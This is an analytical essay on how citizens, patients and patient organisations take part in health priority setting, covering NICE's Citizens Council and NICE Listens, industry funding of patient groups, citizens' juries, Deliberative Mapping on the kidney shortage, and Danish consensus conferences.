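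The first meeting could have been much better. NICE and the facilitators then changed the kinds of session, the balance between them and the style of facilitation. *Better by design?* (2006) reports "encouraging" measurements from the second and third meetings, and *Reactions, reflections and reworkings* (2006) describes "a perceptible rise in the amount of deliberation", though important challenges remained. The researchers also thought the new format gave citizens more scope to use their own expertise.

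NICE appointed the same 30 people for the first three meetings, so new recruits can't explain the rise. This is good evidence that the quality of a group's discussion doesn't depend only on who is in it. Someone comparing a stakeholder panel with the Salford meeting might have concluded that citizens were poor at deliberating, but might have reached a quite different conclusion using a later meeting.

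It is weaker evidence that the new format caused the improvement. By the third meeting, members had more practice, knew one another better and were discussing a different question. The researchers had also given NICE substantial feedback between the second and third meetings, so they were partly studying the effects of their own advice.

Before the Brighton meeting, NICE drew lots to choose ten members to leave and recruited ten replacements. It worried that members would lose their ordinary perspective as they learned more about health policy. But if practice was one reason the discussions improved, replacing members would lose some of that benefit. This is a mild version of the dilemma about length of service that Bagg describes for citizen juries.

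Davies, Wetherell and Barnett also doubted that an equal right to speak makes members equal. They argued that some ways of talking already carry authority, so people who are used to them have an advantage, according to Abelson, Gauvin and Martin's summary in *Practicing the Theory of Public Deliberation*. For instance, a member who talks confidently about costs and evidence may sound more reasonable than one who describes a relative's illness, even if both make a good point.

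The researchers observed NICE's staff as well as the citizens. After the first meeting, staff and facilitators discussed what had gone wrong and how to present the council to outsiders. They anticipated criticism from stakeholders, some of it real and some imagined, and this influenced how they reworked the council. Organised interests could therefore affect the council even though they were not allowed to join it.

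### From the council's answers to NICE's policy

After each meeting, NICE published the council's report for comment, and its Board then decided what to do with the findings. The Board set out its principles in *Social Value Judgements*, first issued in 2005 and revised in 2008. The table shows the council's answers to four questions and NICE's later policy on each.

| Question | Council's answer | NICE's later policy |
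|---|---|---|
| Should some age groups get priority because of their social roles? (2003) | 22 members said no | Social roles at different ages should not affect decisions (2008) |
| Should NICE apply a "rule of rescue"? (2006) | 21 said yes in exceptional cases, 6 said no | No separate rule of rescue (2008) |
| Should public health work particularly benefit the most disadvantaged? (2006) | 15 said yes, 10 preferred the alternative, 1 was undecided | NICE should actively consider reducing health inequalities (2008) |
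| Should the severity of a disease count? (2008) | 24 said yes and 2 said no; all 24 opposed adding it to the QALY calculation | Numerical QALY weights for severe disease (2022) |

NICE's policy on age agrees with the council, but this isn't strong evidence that the council influenced it, because NICE's methods guide from about the same time already gave an extra QALY the same value whoever received it. The council's answer was also narrow. Its members objected to favouring people for the roles they play, such as raising children. NICE still lets its committees restrict a treatment by age if there is clear evidence that it works better in one age group.

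The council's vote on inequalities in health was 15 to 10 (Watts, 2006, *Report on NICE Citizens Council meeting inequalities in health*), close enough that it might easily have gone the other way. If everyone in the country could attend the same meeting and ended up evenly split, a random group of 25 would still divide 15 to 10 or more unevenly about 42% of the time. The 21 to 6 vote on the rule of rescue is much more decisive, since an evenly split public would produce a result at least as lopsided less than 1% of the time. Both calculations understate the uncertainty, because they treat the members as a random sample who did not influence one another.

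### The rule of rescue

NICE asked the council whether to take account of the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in danger, whatever the cost. The members found the term unhelpful, because it could mean anything from emergency surgery to making a dying person more comfortable, and replaced it with "exceptional case". According to NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006), the majority then listed eleven things for NICE to consider, including whether the treatment would prevent immediate death, what alternatives existed, and whether an exception would encourage other patient groups to lobby for poor-value treatments. The six members who disagreed argued that the NHS has no duty to save life at any cost, and has duties to groups as well as individuals.

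NICE's 2008 principles were closer to the view of the six. NICE declined to adopt a separate rule because money spent on one patient is not available for others, who are anonymous and may have nobody to argue for them. The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much* reported that NICE had overruled its own council. Peter Littlejohns, NICE's clinical director, replied that its general guidance already allowed for exceptional cases.

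Both descriptions have some merit. The majority had asked for limited exceptions, not an unlimited duty to rescue, and NICE's committees could already approve some treatments above the normal cost limit. By reframing the question around "exceptional cases", the members made it easier for NICE to answer that nothing needed to change. But they had also asked for criteria for deciding when to make an exception, and NICE chose not to adopt such a rule.

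A few months later, in January 2009, NICE did create a formal exception for some expensive treatments. Its rejection of several drugs for late-stage cancer in 2008 had led to public and political protest. NICE told its committees to consider giving extra weight to treatments that extended the lives of terminally ill patients by at least three months. The patients normally had to have less than two years to live, and the treatment had to be for a small group. Charlton calculates that this raised the effective limit to £50,000 per QALY. NICE approved sunitinib, a kidney cancer drug that cost about that much per QALY. The committee would have had to value the drug's benefits 70% more highly than usual to bring the figure down to £30,000.

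NICE regards this as separate from the rule of rescue because the policy covers a category of patients rather than named individuals. The council's vote may have made the exception easier to accept, and we can't be certain that the protests caused NICE to create it. Still, NICE had considered the council's advice for more than two years without creating a formal exception, and it created one within months of the protests.

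The council had discussed this kind of pressure in November 2008, when it voted on possible reasons for exceeding the cost limit. Most members wanted committees to look beyond economic formulas. But according to NICE's *Departing from the threshold*, nobody voted for "the stakeholders happen to be highly persuasive" as a reason.

### Severity, then and now

NICE eventually took severity into account, as the council had wanted, but it used a formula, which the council had opposed. In January 2008, members wanted committees to take severity "into consideration", using their judgement. They thought adding it to the QALY would make decisions harder to understand, and they didn't want "a mathematical or other formulaic approach", according to NICE's summary of the meeting. In 2022, NICE replaced its end-of-life policy with a formula that multiplies the health benefits of treatments for severe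 diseases by 1.2 or 1.7. With the lower weight, a treatment that costs £36,000 per QALY counts as costing £30,000.

NICE had no obligation to follow advice that was 14 years old. A formula also treats similar cases alike and makes it harder for a committee to favour a disease with a well-organised campaign. But Charlton traces a general move at NICE from broad principles, which the council had helped to write, towards fixed rules of unclear origin.

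The council's influence on decisions about particular drugs is even harder to find. Tony Culyer, a former vice chair of NICE, complained in a 2009 briefing for the Office of Health Economics (OHE) that NICE's appraisal committee hardly ever reported how it had resolved conflicts between values. The committee could have followed the council's advice closely or ignored it, and its reports would have contained little evidence of either.

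### The commissioner's control

NICE could decide what to ask, whom to recruit, when to meet and what to do with the answer. *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* (Haslam, 2016) reports that by 2016 topics usually came from the advisory bodies working on NICE's guidance. This made the questions relevant to real decisions but prevented members from putting a neglected issue on the agenda themselves.

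Members were fairly independent within meetings. They rewrote NICE's question about the rule of rescue. When NICE asked about severity, they also criticised the questionnaire it uses to measure quality of life as "too blunt" and called for a review of the QALY. This suggests that NICE did not control the panel, though it could still have influenced members through its choice of witnesses and background material.

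The council had much less power between meetings. In 2002, NICE planned for it to meet six days a year. By 2016, Haslam, NICE's chair at the time, described one two-day meeting a year. Haslam also said that NICE was using the council's 2014 report to update its principles, but when Charlton checked in 2019, the 2008 version was still in place and the council had not met since 2015. Several of Charlton's interviewees suggested that appraisal committees no longer regularly consulted the principles.

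When a public body stops listening to an organised group, the group can complain to the press or a minister. The Citizens Council had no outside staff or membership to do this on its behalf. Stakeholder delegates are harder to ignore because of their ties to an organisation, although those ties also make them less free to change their minds.

### NICE Listens

*Public values and plurality in health priority setting* reports that NICE consulted on a replacement for the Citizens Council in December 2020. The new programme, NICE Listens, recruits different people for each topic. NICE lists four projects up to 2026.

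| Topic | Workshops held | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Health inequalities | October–November 2021 | 28 |
| Environmental sustainability | October–November 2022 | 23 |
| Choosing topics for guidance | November–December 2023 | 56 |
| Severe disease | July–September 2025 | 23 |

A contract notice describes NICE Listens as doing a similar job to the council in a more flexible format, and values one contract at £131,180. NICE Listens uses new people for each project, which avoids the risk that members will start to think like NICE's staff. But a group that meets for only one project can't ask at a later meeting what happened to its advice.

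Outside contractors run the workshops, which gives participants some protection from NICE's influence, but NICE still has a lot of control. For the 2023 project, it proposed six factors as a starting point, including medical need, the strength of the evidence and the effect on budgets, according to NICE's *Prioritisation Dialogue*. It also wrote the final recommendations, based on what participants had said.

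The 2025 project returned to the question of severity. The contractor recruited 30 people, and 23 completed all four workshops, which lasted ten hours in total. Many participants agreed from the start that severe diseases deserved extra weight. They qualified this view when they learned that a new treatment usually displaces other care, because NICE's approval brings the NHS no extra money. Many came to think that NICE should use the extra weighting infrequently, for highly effective treatments. They were surprised to learn that NICE doesn't know which services lose out. Like the council in 2008, they doubted the formula, and they found its cut-offs and weights arbitrary.

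This is a clear example of citizens changing their views in response to relevant information, but it also shows how much those views depend on what organisers choose to explain. A panel that had heard only from patients waiting for a drug might well have become more generous.

Some participants suggested raising NICE's normal cost limit instead of making so many exceptions. The limit was outside the project's scope, so they had received only enough information about it to discuss severity. In its report on the project, NICE noted that their suggestion was hard to reconcile with their worries about displaced care. On 1 December 2025, the government announced that it would raise the limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 from April 2026. It decided this larger question separately from the project, in which participants spent ten hours on one adjustment to the formula. The government had not yet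 agreed the change when they met, so nobody had told them about it.

NICE and the health department commissioned a larger study of public preferences to build on the project, and its main phase began in January 2026. The study could inform the weights for severe disease, and the final results are due by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

### Ontario's version

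In 2006, the government of Ontario, Canada, set up a citizens' council to advise on its public drug programme. Abelson and colleagues call it "almost identical" to NICE's. The researchers studied a separate Ontario panel on health technologies, which began in 2008 and recruited by lottery. The organisers wrote to 3,500 randomly selected residents, of whom 163 (under 5%) expressed interest, and drew 14 members, balanced by region, age and sex.

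One member of that panel became its informal leader. She did not speak more than everyone else, but other members rarely challenged her, and she asked for extra material that the group used at later meetings. Her views on access to bowel cancer screening influenced which points the panel passed on to the expert committee it advised, and some of those points appeared in a revised document on screening. Measuring speaking time would not have revealed her influence, and readers of the panel's advice could easily have mistaken her priorities for those of all 14 citizens.

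### What a single case can show

Close observation works well for finding this kind of hidden influence. Davies, Wetherell and Barnett could follow a problem from the meeting room to the office where staff redesigned the next meeting, which neither a survey nor a final report would have captured. Close observation can also disprove a general claim, such as the claim that ordinary people will simply accept the question they are given. NICE's council did not do so in 2006.

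But they observed only one council, in its first two years, when it had an unusually attentive commissioner and researchers advising it. They had no recordings of organised interests working on the same questions, so we can't tell from this case whether citizens were more open than delegates. Culyer noted in 2009 that researchers in Toronto had set up an experimental citizens' council that could, in principle, be used to compare different ways of making such decisions.

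## Patients, lay members and patient groups in health technology assessment

NICE consults citizens, and when it appraises particular drugs it also hears from patients and the charities that represent them. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the official appraisal of whether a treatment is worth funding, and HTA agencies in other countries have similar arrangements. Officials tend to call all of this "patient and public involvement", a phrase that covers four quite different roles.

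### Four roles

A patient who testifies can tell a committee what it is like to have the disease or take the drug. According to *Decision making in NICE single technological appraisals*, NICE wants to hear majority views as well as "views held by only a few patients", especially where published research has missed outcomes that matter to patients. A patient may describe a side effect that no trial recorded, but usually can't say how many other people have it.

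A patient organisation can consult its members. At NICE, organisations also comment on which patients, rival treatments and outcomes an appraisal will cover, before they submit written evidence and nominate people to speak. They can therefore influence the scope of the appraisal, whereas a patient who joins at the committee meeting can contribute only after the scope is set.

*It's not evidence, it's insight* distinguishes lay members, who sit on the committee and take part in its decisions, from patients who only give input. A lay member who has sat through many appraisals can compare the cases made for different diseases and notice when the committee is being inconsistent, even without having had any of those diseases. In the United States, patient representatives are voting members of the committees that advise the drug regulator, according to *Financial relationships between patient and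 consumer representatives and the health industry*. Australia's drug funding committee, the PBAC, has a consumer representative who collates patients' comments and raises their concerns at the meeting, as PBAC's *Consumer input* explains.

A citizens' jury usually advises on values and has no say on any particular drug. When money goes to a new drug, other patients lose out, and they can't be invited to testify because nobody knows who they are. Jury members are well placed to consider these patients.

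The first two roles often overlap in practice. Mandeville, Barker and colleagues (2019), in *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment*, looked at 76 "patient experts" whom organisations had nominated to speak to NICE committees and found that 52 were employees, trustees or medical directors of the nominating organisation. Many of them may also have had the disease, but they answered to an organisation, so they were closer to delegates than to unaffiliated patients.

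### Who funds the organisations

Mandeville and colleagues investigated how many of these organisations took money from companies with a stake in the decision. They examined 41 NICE appraisals published in 2015 and 2016, to which 53 patient organisations had contributed. They searched each organisation's accounts, annual reports and website, as well as the payments that drug companies had disclosed. They counted an interest whenever an organisation had received money from the maker of the drug or of a competing product in the year it contributed or the year before.

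Of the 53 organisations, 38 (72%) had at least one such interest. The researchers found 144 interests, and NICE's committees were aware of 30. NICE's rules didn't require disclosure of another 71, because they applied only to people nominated to speak, not to organisations that sent written evidence. Representatives should have declared the remaining 43 but didn't. The gap in the rules therefore accounted for more of the missing information than non-compliance did.

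Most of the organisations did not depend on this money. The median organisation got about 3% of its income from drug companies, although one got nearly 70% from three manufacturers. These figures are uncertain because companies and charities often reported different sums. When the researchers asked the organisations to clear up the differences, about half did not reply and about a third declined to provide data.

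NICE says it amended its policy in response to a study of industry funding. People nominated by an organisation must now declare any money the organisation received from the maker of the drug under review. NICE still doesn't normally exclude these people, arguing that patient experts don't make the decision, though it usually excludes committee members with a direct financial interest. It also argues that a stricter rule for patients would be disproportionate because the manufacturer may attend the meeting.

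That is a reasonable argument against exclusion, but the comparison with the manufacturer is imperfect because everyone knows what the company wants, whereas a patient's testimony carries weight partly because it seems independent. Disclosure is therefore important, but for some time it didn't work well. Gentilini and Rana (2024), in *How are patient inputs considered in HTA?*, studied 15 appraisals of drugs for very rare diseases that NICE completed between January 2022 and August 2024. In five of them, the form asked patient organisations about links with the tobacco industry instead of the drug industry, and all of the organisations reported none.

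Gentilini and Rana write that organisations disclosed drug company funding in eight of the 15 appraisals, but their table shows it in nine. These nine are the only appraisals in which an organisation answered the right question. The largest payment was £74,113, from Novartis to Spinal Muscular Atrophy UK.

Canadian figures are similar. *Information About Canadian Patient Groups’ Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (Lexchin, 2025) examined 180 submissions from 74 patient groups to the national HTA agency. For 87% of the submissions, the group had disclosed a conflict of interest with a drug company, either to the agency or on its website. Canada doesn't require companies or groups to publish payments, and Lexchin found the available records too inconsistent to support firm conclusions about the amounts paid.

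The European drug industry's code requires companies to name the patient organisations they support. For *Five years of pharmaceutical industry funding of patient organisations in Sweden* (2020), Mulinari, Vilhelmsson and colleagues collected 1,337 payment reports for 2014 to 2018 from the Swedish industry's central database. Lexchin cites research showing that the European records are also incomplete, but considers them better than Canada's.

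### Does the money change what groups ask for?

Taylor (2019) replied to the NICE audit on behalf of the charities in *Financial interests of patient organisations*. At the time, he led National Voices, a coalition of English health charities that takes a minority of its income from drug companies. He accepted that charities should disclose more about their interests, but thought agencies should not exclude them. He argued that patients want new medicines, so a charity that agrees with a drug company may simply be doing its job. He also pointed out that some groups are very small and have little time to answer detailed questions about their finances.

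Comparing groups with and without funding is one way to test the first part of this reply. Lexchin (2019) did this in *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views*, using 268 submissions about whether Canada's public drug plans should pay for a drug. Two readers who didn't know about the groups' funding judged whether each submission was positive, neutral or negative about the drug. Lexchin analysed submissions about near-copies of existing biological drugs separately, because a group might have taken money from the maker of the original.

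| Group's funding | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most drugs** | | | |
| From the drug's maker | 191 | 23 | 2 |
| From other drug companies only | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| **Near-copies of biological drugs** | | | |
| From the original's maker, with or without the copy's | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| No funding from the original's maker | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For most drugs, groups that took money from the maker were positive 88% of the time, and groups with no funding were positive 96% of the time. This supports Taylor, since patients seem to want the drug whether or not its maker funds their charity. A man who had served on a NICE appraisal committee for ten years made the same point in a letter to The BMJ. He found patient representatives vital, but "always assumed they would give a biased opinion", with or without company funding.

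However, the comparison would probably miss any influence. Only 23 submissions came from groups without funding, so the true rate of positive views among such groups could be as low as 78%, ten points below the rate among groups funded by the maker. The scale was also crude, because it would count a group as positive whether it wanted the drug for every patient at any price or only for the most severely ill.

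Influence should be easier to see when a company and its patients want different things. The near-copies are closer to such a case, because they usually cost less and take sales from the original. Only 5 of the 20 submissions were positive about the copies, so the groups' enthusiasm evidently didn't extend to every new product. Groups funded by the original's maker were positive in 3 of their 18 submissions, while the two submissions from other groups were both positive. If the five positive views had been spread at random across the 20 submissions, there would have been about a 5% chance that both of those two were positive. Two submissions are far too few to show whether funding influenced the groups' views, and patients who are doing well on the original have their own reasons to worry about being switched to a copy.

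Firmer evidence comes from the United States. Mandeville and colleagues cite a study of responses to official guidelines that discouraged opioid use for chronic pain. Patient and professional organisations that had taken money from opioid manufacturers were significantly more likely to oppose the guidelines. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's position. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* points out that companies are more likely to fund groups that already share their priorities.

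Selective funding can bias an appraisal without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose two charities for the same disease disagree about a drug, one wanting rapid access and the other more evidence of safety. If the manufacturer funds the first, that charity can hire someone to write submissions while the other relies on volunteers. The committee then hears a sincere opinion from an unrepresentative group. Researchers would miss this bias if they checked only whether funded groups had changed their views. They would also need to look at which groups never made a submission.

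Excluding funded groups would often leave nobody to speak for patients. Lexchin notes in a 2025 article that Canada's federal government cut its support for patient groups in the mid-1990s, after which many turned to drug companies. In *UK's NICE must improve its approach to conflicts of interest*, Parvanova and Gentilini suggest treating rare and common diseases differently. When NICE appraised the obesity drug semaglutide, two charities whose representatives had declared payments from its maker, Novo Nordisk, supported wider access to it. A disease with a few dozen patients may have only one organisation, but obesity is so common that NICE could surely have found people without ties to the company. Public funding would address patient groups' reliance on drug companies more directly, though it would give the groups a reason to avoid annoying the government.

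### What committees do with patients' testimony

Gentilini and Rana also traced what happened to patients' arguments. They identified 644 points in the written submissions of organisations and patient experts. They checked whether the manufacturer or doctors had raised the same themes, then looked for themes that NICE's final document explicitly credited to patients.

Manufacturers had also raised 82% of the patients' themes. Their submissions are so long that they cover almost everything, so this overlap may not mean that patients were repeating the company's case. Patients' new points were mainly about access to treatment, costs to families and how a treatment affected their mental health. Doctors hardly ever mentioned mental health or the burden on carers.

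On average, the final documents credited patients with 48% of the themes they had raised. Committees often cited what patients said about daily life with the disease, but never what they had written about a treatment's effect on their mental health, one of the few subjects on which patients had something new to offer. Committees may still have discussed it, since the researchers counted only explicit references. Whether patients were cited also had little to do with whether NICE approved a drug. It approved 14 of the 15, including one for which it had cited only 9% of the patients' themes.

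Researchers who observed a Dutch committee found a similar pattern. *Necessity under construction* describes a meeting about eculizumab, an expensive drug, at which a patient's mother and a doctor made short statements. They argued that paying for the drug was a matter of justice and would benefit society as a whole, but the committee mentioned neither argument. It repeated the mother's appeal for compassion once but did not discuss it. According to *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, Canadian reviewers valued submissions that contained information they couldn't get elsewhere and thought that emotional appeals detracted from the process.

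Lay members have a better chance of being heard, but they may need to speak early. *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection*, an ethnography of NICE committees that write clinical guidelines, explains that in the first few meetings members choose which health outcomes to study. Technical staff then search for research on those outcomes. If a lay member realises at the sixth meeting that fatigue matters more to patients than a blood test result, the committee may have no evidence on fatigue.

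Two larger studies examined whether patients' comments alter decisions, and their results seem to conflict. De Freitas Lopes, Novaes and De Soárez (2023), in *Does patient and public involvement impact public health decision-making?*, analysed 400 online consultations that Brazil's HTA committee held between 2012 and 2021. The committee publishes a preliminary recommendation, invites comments from anyone and then issues its final recommendation. It changed its recommendation in 53 cases (13%), 51 of which ended in approval. The odds of a change were 3.87 times as high when at least 100 patients or relatives had commented (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 13.35).

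In Australia, by contrast, the PBAC recommended drugs less often when patients and other consumers had commented on them. Comaskey, Ratkovic and colleagues reviewed 432 applications in *The Role of Consumer Comments in PBAC Recommendations* and found that the PBAC recommended 39% of the drugs with comments and 62% of those without.

It is unlikely that comments both help drugs in Brazil and harm them in Australia. Patients have most reason to write when a drug seems likely to be refused. In Australia, that would make comments more common for drugs with weak evidence or high prices, which the committee was likely to reject anyway. In Brazil, patients would write in large numbers after a preliminary refusal, when the committee also has most room to change its mind in favour of the drug. The Brazilian analysis adjusted for the type of technology, the disease and the applicant, but not for whether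 the preliminary recommendation was a refusal. Comparing only drugs that the committee had initially refused would be a better test, especially if researchers also recorded whether the company had since cut its price.

### Why patients and the public may disagree

Even a patient organisation with no company funding might want something different from what the general public wants. This needn't mean that either is selfish or badly informed.

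One reason is that patients judge an illness from experience, while healthy people have to imagine it. Suppose the public rates a year with a certain condition at 0.5, where 1 is a year in full health, and patients who have adapted to the condition rate it at 0.7. A cure then adds 0.5 QALYs a year by the public's rating but only 0.3 by the patients'. A drug that extends life without relieving the condition is instead worth more by the patients' rating, at 0.7 QALYs for each extra year compared with the public's 0.5. If that year costs £18,000, the drug costs £36,000 per QALY by the public's rating, just above NICE's current limit, and about £25,700 by the patients'.

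There are good arguments for using patients' ratings and for using the public's. Patients know what the condition is like, and healthy people may overlook how well patients adapt to it. But patients may have adapted by giving up things they once valued, and the public pays for the health service and could get any disease.

The two groups also tend to receive different tasks. In the rare disease appraisals, only 8 of the 644 points patients raised were about the economic evidence. The patients were supporting a particular drug and had no reason to dwell on its price. The citizens at NICE's 2025 workshops, however, grew more cautious after hearing what new treatments displace. Patients might well become more cautious too if NICE gave them the same explanation.

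A useful comparison would ask patients and members of the public the same question, and include patients whose own disease was not under discussion. If people with arthritis ranked treatments for cancer and kidney disease differently from healthy people, the difference would probably come from their experience of illness, since they would have nothing to gain from the ranking. The Quebec trial of patient involvement came close to this design, but it compared patients' priorities with those of health professionals rather than the public.

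### Citizens' juries in health policy

Researchers have also used citizens' juries many times in health policy. *Beyond the Public Health/Political Science Stalemate in Health Inequalities* (Smith, Macintyre and Weakley, 2022) cites a 2014 systematic review by Street and colleagues that found 37 studies reporting on 66 juries. A jury typically has 12 to 24 members, who spend two to seven days hearing witnesses and discussing a question. Many juries were research projects whose organisers made some effort to tell policymakers the results afterwards, so they show more about what citizens conclude after hearing evidence than about what governments do with those conclusions.

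Some juries recommended measures against the interests of a powerful industry. One in Australia unanimously called for regulation to make multinational fast food companies pay tax on their profits in the country where they earn them, and two-thirds of its members wanted rules to reduce fast food advertising. Another jury, in South Australia, also supported regulating food marketing. These recommendations do not show that juries would resist an industry that was actively trying to influence them.

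Juries can also correct officials' assumptions about the public. Smith interviewed 112 people, mostly researchers and policymakers, about reducing health inequalities between rich and poor. Only eight thought the British public had any desire for more egalitarian policies. Yet in a 2016 survey of 1,717 people, most respondents thought that raising the minimum wage and taxing the rich more would probably reduce health inequalities. The survey doesn't prove the interviewees wrong, because people can believe a tax would work without wanting it. It also recorded people's immediate reactions, so Smith and colleagues held juries in Glasgow, Liverpool and Manchester as well, with 57 members in total.

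Smith and colleagues favour juries but warn that they are expensive, that politicians have shown limited interest in them, and that a small group can't easily represent minorities. A permanent body with a legal role might get more attention. Quebec's law on its health commissioner created a forum of 18 citizens and nine experts, which meets three or four times a year and comments on draft recommendations. Abelson and colleagues found that its members knew their views would contribute to reports to the provincial parliament, and expected the commissioner to explain how he had used those views. Members of Ontario's panel on health technologies, a temporary research project, had similar hopes at first but seemed to expect less because the project was a pilot.

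## Citizen panels on technically complex and contested technologies

Health agencies mostly ask citizens about values and leave technical questions to specialists. But with a new technology, it is often hard to separate facts from values. In a 2002 British project, specialists and citizens assessed the same technical options so that their judgments could be compared.

### Deliberative Mapping and the shortage of kidneys

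*Deliberative mapping* (Burgess, Stirling and colleagues, 2007) describes a project on the "kidney gap", the shortage of donor organs for people whose kidneys have failed. Seventeen specialists and 34 citizens assessed six options: transplanting kidneys from pigs, developing stem cell treatments, treating everyone as a donor unless they opt out, encouraging living people to donate, improving transplant services, and preventing kidney disease.

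The organisers used the word "specialist" broadly. *Challenging the 'view from nowhere'* (Davies and Burgess, 2004) lists professors of medicine, a NICE health economist and the director of the national transplant service. It also lists a manager from a company developing pig transplants, an official of the Guild of Catholic Doctors, a research director from the charity Compassion in World Farming, and a kidney transplant patient. Several of these people could easily have sat on a stakeholder panel.

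An agency recruited the citizens in the London borough of Camden, using a questionnaire and quotas instead of a lottery. The organisers divided them into four panels by sex and social class, because they thought people would find it easier to discuss science and sensitive medical matters in such groups. Each panel met on six evenings for an hour and a half each time. Between the fourth and fifth evenings, all four panels spent a day with twelve of the specialists.

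The appraisal has five steps:

1. Participants choose their own criteria, such as safety or cost. Specialists did this individually, and each citizen panel worked out its criteria together.
2. They score every option on every criterion. Specialists gave two scores, one for how well the option might do if things went well and one for if they went badly.
3. The researchers put the scores for each criterion on a common scale, where the worst score becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The formula is (score − worst) / (best − worst).
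4. Participants give each criterion a weight to show how much it matters, and the weights add up to 100%.
5. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the option's overall performance.

Suppose a specialist compares two options on safety (scored out of 10) and the number of extra transplants a year. The figures are invented.

| Option | Safety, bad to good case | On the common scale | Extra transplants, bad to good case | On the common scale |
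|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better transplant services | 7 to 9 | 0.75 to 1 | 200 to 600 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Pig kidneys | 1 to 5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 1 |

If safety has a weight of 60% and extra transplants 40%, better services score 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.53 in the bad case and 0.84 in the good one. Pig kidneys score between 0 and 0.70. Better services look like the safer choice, although pig kidneys could still score higher if they went well and better services went badly.

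A second specialist might accept every figure in the table but give extra transplants a weight of 80%. Better services then score between 0.31 and 0.68, and pig kidneys between 0 and 0.90. The two specialists agree on the facts but disagree about what matters. If they had disagreed about whether pig viruses could infect patients, their figures in the table would have differed, though their weights might have been identical. An ordinary panel's vote would not show whether its members disagreed about the facts or about what matters.

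The common scale can give a small difference a large effect. If the safest option scored 9 and the least safe 8, they would still become 1 and 0. Participants therefore need to consider the actual gap between the options when they set their weights, which is hard even for people used to this kind of exercise.

### Similar rankings

The specialists' and citizens' final rankings were broadly similar, and both groups put pig kidneys last. The clearest split was among the specialists, where the stakeholder subgroup ranked a different option first from the others. With only 17 specialists in total, each subgroup was so small that one or two different recruits might have changed its top choice.

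Both groups ranked pig kidneys last, but two groups ranking six options at random would agree on the last option one time in six. The similarity of the full rankings is better evidence that citizens can handle a technical comparison after about nine hours of meetings and a day with specialists. Later events also support one of the citizens' reasons for doubting pig kidneys. They thought the technology was too far off to help patients who were waiting at the time, and surgeons did not transplant a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient until March 2024.

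However, the two rankings weren't independent. Davies and Burgess report that the day with the specialists had a critical effect on many citizens' scores. Support grew for prevention and for reforms within the health service. Citizens thought the doctors were cautious about pig kidneys and stem cells, and found this caution convincing. The more citizens' scores moved towards what doctors told them, the weaker their agreement with specialists is as an independent check on the specialists' judgment, though it does show that citizens could take in technical advice and apply it to their own criteria.

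### How the citizens decided whom to believe

Davies and Burgess used transcripts of the panels' meetings to find out why citizens believed some specialists and not others. All four panels found the people they called "the doctors" most credible: a Department of Health official who had worked in hospitals, a senior figure at a London teaching hospital, and someone from the British Medical Association. Citizens liked that these three had dealt with patients and listened carefully to questions. Davies and Burgess think it also helped that two of the three fitted the popular image of a doctor as a kindly, middle-aged white man.

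Citizens complained that the two specialists from companies developing new technologies answered every question in terms of their own field and had little to say about what patients needed now, though they didn't think the specialists were lying. One woman worried that researchers could become so absorbed in the science that they forgot they had to produce results. After the workshop, many on the middle-class women's panel rejected the high-technology options altogether.

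The citizens considered the director of an institute of complementary medicine the least credible specialist, even though many of them found him pleasant and sympathised with his approach. A photographer who had "always had an inclination towards the alternative" decided that the director sounded like a charlatan. Another man in the same panel noticed that the other specialists were willing to combine complementary and conventional medicine, while the director dismissed conventional medicine entirely. A minority trusted him, mainly because he shared their outlook.

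Some of these clues are more reliable than others. A specialist who can't work with anyone in neighbouring fields may well be wrong, so the men had a sensible reason for doubt. A kind manner is almost no evidence that someone's claims are true, and a company scientist with a poor manner could have the best data. The citizens used both kinds of clue, and the transcripts can't show how much each contributed to their scores.

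The men's and women's panels also approached the task differently. The men paid more attention to whether specialists cooperated with one another and whether a regulator supervised their work. The women cared more about whether specialists understood patients and families, and they thought they had knowledge of their own to offer. Many of the women came away frustrated because they had wanted to tell the professionals what they thought, but the professionals did most of the talking. Men in the working-class panel, by contrast, learned so much that their prepared questions seemed redundant, and they were afraid of looking uninformed.

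With only two panels of each sex, these differences could easily come from the particular people involved, and Davies and Burgess warn against treating them as fixed traits of men or women. Commissioners can still learn from the frustrations. A question-and-answer session suited people who wanted information, but it gave little opportunity to those who thought the specialists had overlooked something.

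### Consensus conferences in Denmark

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body with close links to parliament, brought specialists before citizens at "consensus conferences". It held more than 20 of them between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia. The government then dissolved the board, and a private foundation took over its work.

*Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) describes how the organisers of a conference put together a panel of 14 to 16 citizens and a planning committee of six to eight professionals with different expertise. A science journalist often writes the introductory material, and the committee approves it. At preparatory meetings, the citizens draft their questions and choose experts from a list of suggestions. The experts answer in public, and the citizens then withdraw to write a joint statement.

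Blok studied a four-day conference in May 2003 at which citizens assessed environmental economics. Economists in this field estimate the monetary value of environmental benefits so that governments can compare them with costs. The subject was unusual because it was a branch of expertise instead of a product such as a genetically modified crop. The economists had to defend their methods against other experts who rejected them, and were not very successful. Blok attributes this largely to their failure to reflect on the values behind their work.

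Putting a price on a clean lake involves difficult statistics, but it also assumes that money can replace a lake. Citizens can question that assumption without following the statistics. Blok suggests calling consensus conferences "expert dissent conferences" because they expose disagreements among experts, which citizens can then judge. Fixdal (1997), in *Consensus conferences as ‘extended peer groups’*, considers them as a way for people affected by a decision to criticise scientific advice.

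None of this establishes how accurate the citizens' statements were. Blok had no access to their private discussions and used their statement to infer which experts had convinced them, not to check its facts. A 1995 conference on gene therapy shows why such a check would be useful. Experts, referring to Danish practice, told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments. Citizens have little choice but to accept a statement like that, so if the experts had been wrong, the panel would have repeated their mistake in good faith.

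The conferences' influence is also hard to measure. After the 1987 conference on gene technology, parliament decided not to fund work on genetically engineered animals in a research programme. After the 1989 conference on food irradiation, it opposed irradiating any food except dry spices. The timing is consistent with the panels influencing parliament, but members may already have shared the public's doubts. In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and concluded that public participation should assist decision-making, not replace it.

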